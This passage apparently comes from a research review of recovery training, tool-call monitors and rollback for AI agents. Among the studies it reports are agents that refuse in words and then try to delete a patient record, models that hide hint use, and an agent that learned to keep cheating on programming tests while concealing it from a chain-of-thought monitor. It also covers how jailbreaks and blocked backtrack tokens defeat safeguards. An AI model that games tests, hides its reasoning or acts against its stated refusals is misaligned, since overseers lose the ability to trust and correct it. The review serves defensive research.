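| Prefilling | 85.0 | 2.6 | 98.9 |
| GCG | 62.5 | 16.5 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive | 73.0 | 21.0 | 36.5 |
| AutoDAN | 84.0 | 37.0 | 84.5 |

Under AutoDAN, 15.5% of replies had no reset and 37.0% of attacks succeeded, so at least 21.5% of attacks succeeded after a reset. The jailbreak prompt is still there when the model starts again, so a reset has the same weakness as plain resampling.

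A reset is also wasteful when a long answer contains one bad sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to go back only as far as the bad passage. The model writes a backtrack token, repeats the bad passage, writes a safe replacement and carries on. In a test with 100 answers that an attacker had already steered into toxic text, attacks on Gemma 2 9B succeeded 9% of the time with BSAFE and 45% with a reset method. The test answers followed the same pattern as BSAFE's training data, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

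A follow-up found that this training data made ordinary answers worse. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, report that a model trained on it won only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard model. They built new data by inserting harmful passages into good answers, which brought the figure to 49.4%. Their model no longer repeats the bad passage. It names the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove. They then added reinforcement learning, with a language model as critic and these rewards:

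| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes safe text without backtracking | 1.0 |
| Writes unsafe text without backtracking | −1.0 |
| Retracts unsafe text and continues well | 1.0 |
| Retracts unsafe text and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Retracts acceptable text | −0.5 |

The rewards implicitly set a threshold for backtracking. Suppose a passage is unsafe with probability q, and the model always writes a good continuation after retracting it. The expected reward is then q − 0.5(1 − q) for backtracking and (1 − q) − q for carrying on, so backtracking is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. Training sets this initial threshold, and an operator can later shift it by making the backtrack token more or less likely.

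On harmful requests from the LMSYS chat collection, attacks succeeded 1% to 2% of the time against models trained to backtrack, compared with 14% to 17% after fine-tuning on the new data alone. When the researchers blocked the backtracking tokens in one model, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the standard model's 24%. So most of the protection came from retracting harmful text rather than avoiding it, and anyone able to block those tokens could remove that protection.

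### Chain-of-Guardrail: when a model recognises a risk and complies anyway

The reset and backtrack studies dealt with replies, but a reasoning model may make the harmful decision earlier, in its chain of thought. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for that decision using 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. They divided each chain into risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy, and checked whether the model had identified the danger before it gave an unsafe answer.

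In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases the researchers analysed, the model had recognised that the request was harmful but answered anyway. They call this self-jailbreak, and it accounted for 93.7% of the unsafe cases from DeepSeek-R1. In one example, a model recognises that a question about building a bomb is harmful, then supposes that the user could be a student, and answers. Across five models, 57% to 59% of self-jailbreaks relied on adding a warning to the harmful answer, and 37% to 41% reinterpreted the request as innocent. In the rest, the prompt's logic confused the model.

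The reasoning itself seems to contribute to the problem. Switching it on in three Qwen3 models raised the share of harmful answers by 3.3 to 10.6 percentage points.

Their training method, Chain-of-Guardrail, uses the model's own failures on about 15,000 harmful queries. A classifier identifies the type of self-jailbreak, and the model then corrects its reasoning in one of two ways:

- Safety Recomposition keeps the recognition of risk but rewrites the analysis and the response strategy.
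- Safety Backtrack keeps the flawed reasoning and adds a self-check that revisits the mistake.

The model writes a new answer from the corrected reasoning, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result. These recomposed chains no longer contain a mistake to recover from, so strictly speaking, only Safety Backtrack teaches recovery.

Safety Backtrack also has to avoid teaching the model to make the mistake. The flawed reasoning stays in the input, but the model is trained to reproduce only the self-check and the answer. When Qwen3-8B was trained on the flawed reasoning too, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.0% to 22.4%.

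They compared both versions with SafeKey, which strengthens safety signals at the point where the model has restated the query and is about to judge it. The table averages five safety tests and four tests of mathematics, science and programming:

| Model | Training | Attack success (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 41.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeKey | 9.4 | 73.5 |
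| Qwen3-8B | Safety Recomposition | 11.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Safety Backtrack | 11.5 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 39.8 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | SafeKey | 9.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety Recomposition | 6.1 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety Backtrack | 9.9 | 83.6 |

Chain-of-Guardrail's clear advantage is reasoning accuracy. SafeKey was slightly safer on the 8B model, and on both models it resisted PAIR better, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite the request. On Qwen3-32B, PAIR succeeded 10.4% of the time with SafeKey and 17.1% with Safety Recomposition.

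The comparison doesn't establish that correcting only the faulty steps preserved accuracy, because the methods also used different training data. Chain-of-Guardrail's data came from the model itself, which probably changes the model's existing behavior less. All the training queries were harmful, and the tests in the comparison didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the rate of needless refusals is unknown.

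### Self-ReSET: practice on the model's current mistakes

Chain-of-Guardrail collects mistakes once, before training, but a model's mistakes change as it learns. *Self-ReSET* collects them throughout reinforcement learning, using 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels the reasoning at every token.
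3. Two consecutive unsafe labels mark the chain as an error.
4. The system cuts the chain at its first unsafe label and stores the prompt with this unsafe prefix. The store holds 256 prefixes, and new ones replace the oldest.
5. In later rounds, the model starts from a stored prefix if there is one, and writes 16 continuations.
6. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if the final answer to a harmful prompt is safe, or if the answer to a harmless prompt is safe and not a refusal. Otherwise it earns 0.

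Training makes continuations with higher rewards more likely. Attempts that begin from a stored prefix never add new prefixes to the store, which prevents errors from compounding.

Two consecutive unsafe labels signal an error, but the published formula can cut the chain at an earlier, isolated unsafe label. For example, if six tokens are labelled safe, unsafe, safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, the last two signal the error, but the formula cuts the chain at the second token.

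#### How much the guard's errors matter

The researchers checked the guard on 2,935 partial chains, with GPT-4o as the reference. It missed 904 unsafe chains and wrongly flagged 104 safe ones. Together with the reported precision of 94.2%, these figures imply that only about 340 of the chains were safe, so the guard wrongly flagged roughly 30% of the safe chains. The researchers conclude from the precision that the guard rarely raises false alarms, but precision was high because nearly nine in ten chains were unsafe.

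Such a guard would be a poor run-time monitor, but its errors do less harm in training. If it flags an acceptable prefix by mistake, the model practises continuing from that prefix, and the reward still depends on the answer. Missed unsafe prefixes matter more, because the model never practises recovering from them.

#### Results on unfamiliar attacks

The harmful training prompts were direct requests, so jailbreaks were new to the model. This table gives attack success on WildJailbreak and on Fortress, a set of expert-written attacks concerning national security and public safety. "Ordinary RL" is the same reinforcement learning algorithm without stored prefixes, and "fixed prefixes" is RECAP, a method that starts some attempts from flawed reasoning prepared in advance:

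| Model | Test | Before training (%) | Ordinary RL (%) | Fixed prefixes (%) | Self-ReSET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak | 51.9 | 29.5 | 25.1 | 8.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Fortress | 50.4 | 33.6 | 30.5 | 17.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | WildJailbreak | 51.2 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fortress | 52.0 | 25.8 | 18.5 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 44.0 | 17.2 | 19.8 | 4.9 |
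| Qwen3-8B | Fortress | 51.1 | 37.3 | 37.5 | 22.8 |

Training the model to recover from its own recent mistakes beat both alternatives in every row of the table. Fortress is a stricter test than WildJailbreak, because some of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak's training set. Llama Guard 3, which judged these results, was not one of the models that supervised training, so the gains are unlikely to come from exploiting one guard model's errors.

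The training did little harm to the models' other behavior. Qwen3-8B answered 98.8% of XSTest's safe questions before training and 96.4% after, while the two distilled models answered slightly more after training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by 1.0 to 2.7 points.

Recovery was much weaker when the drift was subtle. H-CoT, an attack that hides a harmful aim inside reasoning that looks harmless, still succeeded 76.5% of the time against the distilled Qwen model and 63% against the distilled Llama model.

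The weaker models, at least, also had trouble recovering from long drift. The distilled Qwen model reached a safe answer 74.8% of the time when forced to continue from 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning, but only 39.7% of the time after a complete unsafe chain. Qwen3-8B's rate fell less, from 87.7% to 81.1%. An external controller has an advantage here because it can delete the unsafe text before the model continues.

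### Trained recovery compared with external rollback

Self-ReSET took about 150 hours on H100 processors for each model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the backtracking method with reinforcement learning took about 800 hours on older A100s. An external monitor avoids that training but adds work to every reply. SafeThink, for example, added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds in the tests by Ghosal and colleagues. If each second of delay used one processor for a second, 150 hours of training would equal the monitor's work on 0.9 to 5.4 million replies. This rough estimate suggests that trained recovery uses less compute for a busy service, while external rollback uses less for a small one. Trained recovery also adds some work at run time, because the model still writes the text it retracts.

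A text-based guard can monitor a new model immediately, although its thresholds need checking. Trained recovery exists only in the weights of the model that was trained, and later fine-tuning can remove it. In the BSAFE paper, fine-tuning a protected Gemma 2 9B model on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of prefilling attacks on the HEx-PHI benchmark from 5.7% to 80.3%, even with an existing safeguard that limits how much the first few tokens of a reply can change. A safeguard based on the backtracking tokens held the rate to 7.7%. Fine-tuning the model doesn't remove an external monitor, and a customer who can't retrain a commercial model can still use one on its text.

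Neither approach automatically carries over to unassigned work, because all these methods used harmful content in training. There is therefore no reason to expect the travel agent to retract its search for a payment card. Self-ReSET's procedure could in principle be adapted, but it would need a guard that detects departures from the task and a reward that penalises them.

External rollback is easier to audit than trained recovery because the controller can record each score, alarm and return point. Reset and backtrack tokens make trained recovery partly auditable, since an operator can count them and see where they occur. Models trained with Chain-of-Guardrail or Self-ReSET recover in ordinary prose, such as a remark that they should reconsider the implications. The researchers had to run a guard over the reasoning of Self-ReSET's models to measure how often they recovered. An operator checking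 whether trained recovery still works would have to do the same, at least on a sample of traffic.

### Whether this training could teach concealment

If training rewards reasoning that looks safe, a model might learn to leave out unsafe thoughts while still acting on them. Other experiments have found that penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought can have this effect. The risk for each method depends on what it rewards.

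Self-ReSET rewards only the final answer. The guard's labels select the starting points but don't affect the score of the new reasoning, so the model isn't directly rewarded for making its reasoning look better to the guard. Training could still affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. The objection applies more to Safety Recomposition, which trains the model to imitate reasoning with the unsafe analysis removed. Safety Backtrack leaves the mistake visible and trains the correction. The reinforcement learning method with backtracking rewards text in which a critic finds no violation. The published version applies this reward to the reply, but applying it to a chain of thought would directly reward the model for making its reasoning look safe to the critic.

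Neither Mao and colleagues nor Self-ReSET tested for concealment. Mao and colleagues checked that training left habits such as verification and backtracking largely unchanged, but only on mathematics problems, where there was nothing to conceal. The lower attack success rates are some reassurance about harmful content, because dangerous instructions have to appear in the answer to be useful, and the judges read the answers. The rates don't show whether an agent would write an innocent plan and then take an unauthorised action.

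To test whether training has taught a model to conceal unsafe reasoning, it would be better to run OpenAI's intervention tests, which plant a hint in the prompt, before and after training and compare how often a monitor detects the hint's influence. Counting the harmful answers that follow clean-looking reasoning would not be enough. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers before training, 10 of which follow clean-looking reasoning, and 10 harmful answers after training, 7 of which do. The share has risen from 10% to 70%, but that could happen without any concealment if training fixed the obvious cases and left the subtle ones.

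## Monitoring and rollback when steps change the outside world

An agent that sends an email, erases a file or buys a ticket changes something that a controller cannot undo by deleting text. If the travel agent returns to step 2 after buying the ticket, it may buy a second one, because nothing in its context shows that it has already paid.

A monitor for agents therefore has to check each tool call after the model proposes it and before the software runs it.

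### Which actions an agent can undo

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* calls any operation that changes an outside system a write. A write is irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state with the means and information available to it at recovery time. Erasing a file is therefore irreversible unless a copy is available.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

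1. A version history or an earlier copy holds the complete previous state.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An email to a client fails the third condition even if the agent can delete the stored message. The seat purchase fails it too, because the railway has received the payment. A refund would compensate the traveller, perhaps minus a fee, but would not restore the earlier state.

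Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 servers into five classes by their broadest effect. They labelled 333 as read-only, 31 as exactly restorable and 18 as compensable. They put 115, more than half of the tools that change anything, in the highest class, which includes any delivery of content to outsiders. These draft labels may be too optimistic. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and raised 67 but lowered only 6.

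### SafetyDrift: forecasting a violation

An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to someone outside the company. Each action can look acceptable by itself, but together they leak data. *SafetyDrift* defines safety drift as a sequence of actions that each pass a safety check in their immediate context but together violate a safety property.

Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules map these three facts to one of five risk levels. Reading the confidential file puts the agent at "mild", and saving a summary leaves it there if the save is reversible. Sending the email moves it directly to "violated".

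The forecast treats the risk level as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next level depends only on the current one. The researchers estimated these probabilities from 285 recorded runs:

| Current level | Next: safe (%) | Mild (%) | Elevated (%) | Critical (%) | Violated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54 | 32 | 14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 81 | 12 | 7 |
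| Critical | – | – | – | 93 | 7 |

An agent at "mild" can reach a violation within two steps by jumping there at once, by staying at "mild" and then jumping, or by passing through "elevated". The total probability is

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

The forecast probability of a violation within five steps is 46.3%. The forecast for any number of steps h comes from writing the table as a matrix, with a final row that makes a violation permanent, and raising that matrix to the power h. The forecast is the entry in the current level's row and the "violated" column.

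The model also implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation, but only because it has no state for finishing the task.

Kinds of task differ greatly, so the monitor uses a separate table for each instead of the pooled one. In communication tasks, an agent at "mild" has an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance is below 5% from any level. The researchers call a level with a forecast above 85% a point of no return, but an agent there may not have done anything irreversible yet, and a controller can still stop it.

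On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. It gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. A language model that judged each action separately caught 53% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe runs. Given the three latest actions, it caught 58% of the violations and wrongly flagged 47% of the safe runs.

The type of task could explain most of the monitor's success. Across the 357 runs, every communication run and 80% of data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of the rest. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at what the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor caught 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. The results therefore provide little evidence that the monitor can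 predict which data-handling runs will end in a violation.

The labels are also crude because the rules check whether the agent used an email tool after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. An agent that carefully removed the private details could still count as a violator.

A monitor can catch this kind of leak without a forecast by tracking what the agent has read. Once the agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In replays of recorded runs, the guard would have requested approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify that action. A rule that separates only reads from writes would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 benign runs, the guard added nine approval requests, but the total was 1,904, or about 1.6 per run.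 That may be enough for people to stop reading them carefully.

### StepSafe: when to ask and when to stop

Early warning has a drawback: the earlier the alarm, the more likely it is to interrupt a run that would have stayed safe. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, train a monitor to adjust its response as harm approaches. They mark three points in each unsafe run:

- The signal is the first action that makes the risk visible.
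- The boundary is the first action that violates the rules.
- The harm is the first action that does irreversible damage. The monitor's last chance to prevent it is just before this action runs.

In the train example, the search for a payment card at step 3 is the signal. If retrieving the card details at step 4 breaks the access rules, step 4 is the boundary, and the purchase at step 5 is the harm. Two or all three of these points can fall on the same action.

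At each step the monitor can let the action run (Continue), pause for clarification (Ask) or block the action (Stop). Training rewards these choices as follows:

| Stage | Train example | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | Steps 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | Step 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| At the boundary, with harm still to come | Step 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
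| Between the boundary and the harm | None | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| At the harm | Step 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The monitor gives several responses at the same point in a recorded run, and training compares each response's reward with the average of the others. Suppose its four responses at step 3 are Ask (reward 1), Stop (0.5) and two Continues (−1 each). Ask then scores 1 − (0.5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1.5, Stop scores 0.83 and each Continue scores −1.17. Training then makes Ask more likely at that point, and Stop more likely by a smaller amount. A single reward for the whole run would penalise a correct Continue at step 1 because of a miss at step 5.

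To reduce false alarms, the monitor also writes rules that explain why the flags it repeatedly raises on safe steps are wrong. Training keeps a rule only if it dismisses at least half of the sampled false alarms and none of the matched real violations. The remaining rules then guide the monitor's reasoning during training.

For some of the training runs, Gu and colleagues had language models write 512 pairs, each with one unsafe run and one benign run. The two runs are identical up to the boundary and then differ in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. An alarm before the boundary would stop both runs, so the monitor has to evaluate the action itself. The pairs also show a limit of forecasting, since no monitor can distinguish two runs while they are still identical.

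### StepGuard: safe and unsafe continuations of the same run

StepGuard (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the strongest earlier open-weight monitor in Gu and colleagues' comparison. Its training data also contain matched runs. A language model first writes a run with one designated unsafe action. The system then keeps everything before that action and generates two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses the risky action and one in which it recognises the risk and finds a safe way to continue the task. A separate benign run uses the same set of tools, so the monitor can't learn to treat a payment tool as dangerous in itself.

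StepGuard learns to classify actions as safe or unsafe, with no option to ask. Its training gives more weight to whichever class it currently judges less accurately. The gap between its accuracy on safe and unsafe actions was 8 percentage points, compared with 13 under standard reinforcement learning.

Both training sets include actions that exceed an agent's authority, so these monitors are more likely to catch the travel agent's purchase than a monitor trained only on harmful content. However, neither study reports separate results for that kind of drift.

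Gu and colleagues tested both monitors, along with others, on five collections of recorded runs:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time (%) | Safe runs left alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6 | 80.0 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7 | 74.8 |
| StepGuard | 32.7 | 78.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0 | 80.9 |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 22.2 | 88.5 |
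| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 18.0 | 82.5 |

The smaller StepSafe model beat StepGuard on both measures, but it still interrupted one safe run in five. If 0.5% of runs drifted, as in the earlier service example, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. That error rate might be tolerable if an alarm only prompted a quick question to the user, but not if it ended the task.

In 1,260 unsafe runs with at least one action before the harm, the larger StepSafe model first intervened at the harmful step in 29.3%, missed the harm in 10.9%, and intervened sooner in the rest. Gu and colleagues classify an intervention two or more steps before the harm as early because it may stop unrelated work. But it can still come after the signal, when their own rewards favour asking.

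A language model read each complete run and then placed the three points, and a second model checked the labels used for training. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the position of the signal is subjective, so they measure timing from the harm.

The StepSafe tests replay recorded actions, so they don't show what an agent does after a monitor interrupts it. Zheng and colleagues did test StepGuard on running agents. AgentDojo and AgentDyn measure how well agents resist attacks while doing useful work, and AgentHarm tests whether they carry out harmful tasks. For AgentHarm, the first two columns give a score for malicious actions, not a success rate:

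| Test | Attack success, no guard (%) | With StepGuard (%) | Ordinary tasks completed, no guard (%) | With StepGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 | 1.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| AgentDyn | 21.2 | 9.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9 | 52.8 |

On AgentDojo, the protection had no measurable drawback for ordinary work. On AgentHarm, the agent completed 18 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. The reported average loss of 2.8 points understates the drawback because it covers only the other two tests. Checking every call on AgentDojo took about 0.6 seconds per call, or 7% of the total task time.

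Zheng and colleagues also hand-labelled 100 runs from a dataset unrelated to their training data. StepGuard classified 88% of the unsafe runs correctly but only 76% of the safe ones, so false alarms are a problem for this monitor too.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A monitor that reads only the text may treat an agent as safe when it refuses a harmful request. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found that some agents refuse and then attempt the action anyway. They also call this safety drift, meaning the erosion of a stated intention rather than a series of actions that each look safe.

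The researchers gave seven models tools to read and write files and run Python code, with up to ten turns per task. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six models refused in words, but the researchers scored four of them (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) as acting against their refusal. In one run, the model called the request unethical and illegal, read the database file several times and then tried to run code to delete the record.

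This is a small pilot with older models and one run per model on that task, so it can't establish how common the behaviour is. Under the stated scoring rule, any tool call on a malicious task counts as a failure, so just reading the file could have counted as one. The software also kept prompting for further steps after a refusal. Ending the task at the refusal would have prevented the later actions, and is a simple safeguard for any agent.

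Yu, Carroll and Bentley propose a check that compares each tool call with what the agent has already said it will not do. In a replay of the recorded failures, the check flagged every unsafe call before the first change to a file or database. The check reused detection code from the scorer that had analysed those same runs, so the result is only weak evidence that it would work on new ones. Still, the pilot gives a reason to check the tool call even when the preceding text is a clear refusal.

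### Deciding whether to roll back or call a person

Some drift will get past the monitor. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* sets out what to do next. A small language model, separate from the agent, works backwards from a suspected starting point supplied by another detector:

1. Judge whether the current step serves the task.
2. If it doesn't, list the writes that succeeded and any reads unrelated to the task.
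3. If there are writes, look up the documentation of the applications involved and sort the writes into reversible and irreversible.
4. Move back one step and repeat, until several steps in a row serve the task.
5. If the drifted steps contain no writes, return to the step before the drift. If they contain any, send a person a report of what happened.

In the train example, an alarm at step 4 triggers a rollback to step 2, because the agent has only looked up information so far. If an alarm occurs after the purchase at step 5, the system alerts a person instead.

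The published system calls a person even if every write is reversible. The researchers leave for future work a version that undoes reversible writes automatically, returns to the earlier step and escalates only irreversible writes. Their caution seems sensible, because if a recovery model wrongly classified a write as reversible, the system might resume with the damage still in place. A language-model judge scored the better of their two trained recovery models 0.78 out of 1 for assessing reversibility, compared with 0.95 for judging whether a step served the task.

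A rollback can also fail because the cause of the drift is still there. If a malicious email diverted the agent, the agent may open it again after returning to the earlier step. In such cases the recovery model adds a warning to the agent's context.

The researchers tested recovery on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, with GPT-4o as the agent. Without recovery, drift reduced task completion to zero. The trained recovery model brought completion to 27.5% when the cause was temporary, compared with 35.3% in runs without drift, and to 35.0% when the cause persisted, compared with 42.5%. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, recovery from a persistent cause reached only 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without drift, because the agent often failed to use the warning. All these tests involved read-only drift, so they don't measure how well the system decides when to call a person.

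The decision rule also assumes that reading changes nothing outside the system, but an agent can leak data in the address of a web page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's guard caught 11 additional attacks only because it treated page requests as possible leaks. A controller that classifies such a request as a read would roll back and continue without reporting the leak.

### Restoring the environment and keeping the lesson

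RIR, the recovery method in Yu and colleagues' *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, saves copies of the environment and the agent's context before each action and restores both when it rolls back. It stores lessons from failed attempts separately, so they are not lost.

Restoring the environment and keeping the lessons both contribute to the result. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 76.8% of the time with the full method. That fell to 70.5% when the system kept the lessons but didn't restore the environment, and to 69.4% when it restored the environment but discarded the lessons.

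Because RIR aims at task success, its review schedule would be risky for an agent that can do irreversible things. Unless the agent asks for help, the next review comes after

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

steps, where ρ is the urgency from 0 to 1. With the default limits of 4 and 8 and an urgency of 0.5, that is six steps, which is long enough for the travel agent to find the card and buy the seat. A safety controller would also need a check immediately before every irreversible action. RIR's tests used simulated worlds and a file workspace that the system could restore, so they provide no evidence about payments or sent messages.

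Restoring a system to exactly its earlier state can erase changes that other people have made since. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, preserved edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created could also delete a row added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A controller should therefore check for later changes before it restores anything.

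In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined whether a rollback would have helped in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. According to their analysis, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An agent, a tool or a checker had flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Claude labelled the runs, using one instance per run. Most of the runs were ordinary task failures, so the proportions may differ for unsafe drift.

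One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's context would not have changed the account name back.

An agent restored to an earlier state can also repeat actions that have already taken effect, such as payments. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request an identifier and ignoring duplicates, but a language model may word the second request differently, so the identifiers may not match. The controller should keep a log of completed actions outside the saved state and show it to the agent after a rollback.

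Planning the recovery before the action runs avoids some of these problems. *POLAR* (2026) plans a sequence of recovery steps for a proposed tool call, which a reviewer can inspect before approving the call. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme counts a change as restorable from a saved copy only after confirming that the copy exists. If the copy fails, the call returns to its original class, and under the default settings the agent must ask a person before proceeding with anything it can't restore exactly.

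## Drift that does not show in the written reasoning

In the train example, the monitor could raise an alarm at step 3 because the agent wrote that it would look for a payment card. Suppose the agent had written only about arrival times and then called the booking tool. Every step would score close to the benign average of 0.10, and a lower threshold would add false alarms without catching the purchase. Four causes can produce this kind of miss:

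| Cause | Train example | What might still reveal the drift |
|---|---|---|
| The text omits what drove the decision | An advertisement on the timetable page prompts the purchase, and the agent never mentions it | Running the task again without the advertisement |
| The model reasons without writing | The agent settles on the purchase in its internal computation | Hidden states, the tool call |
| Training has taught the model to write innocently | The agent presents the purchase as part of looking up trains | The tool call, perhaps hidden states |
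| The service hides the raw reasoning | The agent writes about the card, but the customer gets a summary that leaves it out | The provider's own monitor |

### Text that leaves out what drove the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the considerations that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

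The researchers also trained models in six settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In those five settings, even a monitor that interpreted the written reasoning perfectly would have found almost nothing to flag.

These models are old, and they can easily use a hint without working anything out, so the percentages are weak evidence about plans that take many steps. A monitor can also be useful when the written reasoning is not fully faithful. If the travel agent writes "buy a seat" but never mentions the advertisement, the monitor still catches the drift, although it misses the cause.

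### Reasoning without writing

A model does some computation before every token, so it can solve easy problems without writing any steps. One measure of this ability is the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model gets right 50% of the time when it has to answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5.

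The estimate for Astra is rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gives 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. The raw scores are firmer evidence. Without written reasoning, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for Astra, and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 from 28% to 92%. Astra's prompt was different, which may account for a little of the gain.

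The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a similar jump. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from this testing that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

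OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control what the chain contains. Performance without a chain improves as the perplexity of the base model falls, that is, as the model gets better at predicting text before any training to reason or follow instructions. Some changes of architecture also improve performance without a chain. A looped model, for example, passes the text through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so it can do more computation between written words.

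draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports the same link with perplexity. Newer base models also tend to differ in size, data and design, so a correlation across models can't isolate one cause. But pretraining works by lowering perplexity, so if the link holds, unwritten reasoning will improve as a by-product of ordinary progress.

How much this matters depends on the kind of drift. A person could decide in seconds that a traveller might want a seat, so even GPT-5.5 could probably have made that decision without writing anything. Models may tend to write such decisions down, but they don't have to. A long plan with many dependent steps is more likely to require written reasoning.

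### Training that teaches innocent-looking text

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent on programming tasks where it could pass the tests by cheating. At first the agent often wrote openly that it would cheat, and a weaker model that read its reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions. The researchers then made the agent's reward depend partly on the verdict of the monitor that read its reasoning. With enough of this training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

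Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, built a similar model from Qwen2.5-7B to test whether the damage can be repaired. The model cheated on 86.3% of programming tasks. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the honest ones.

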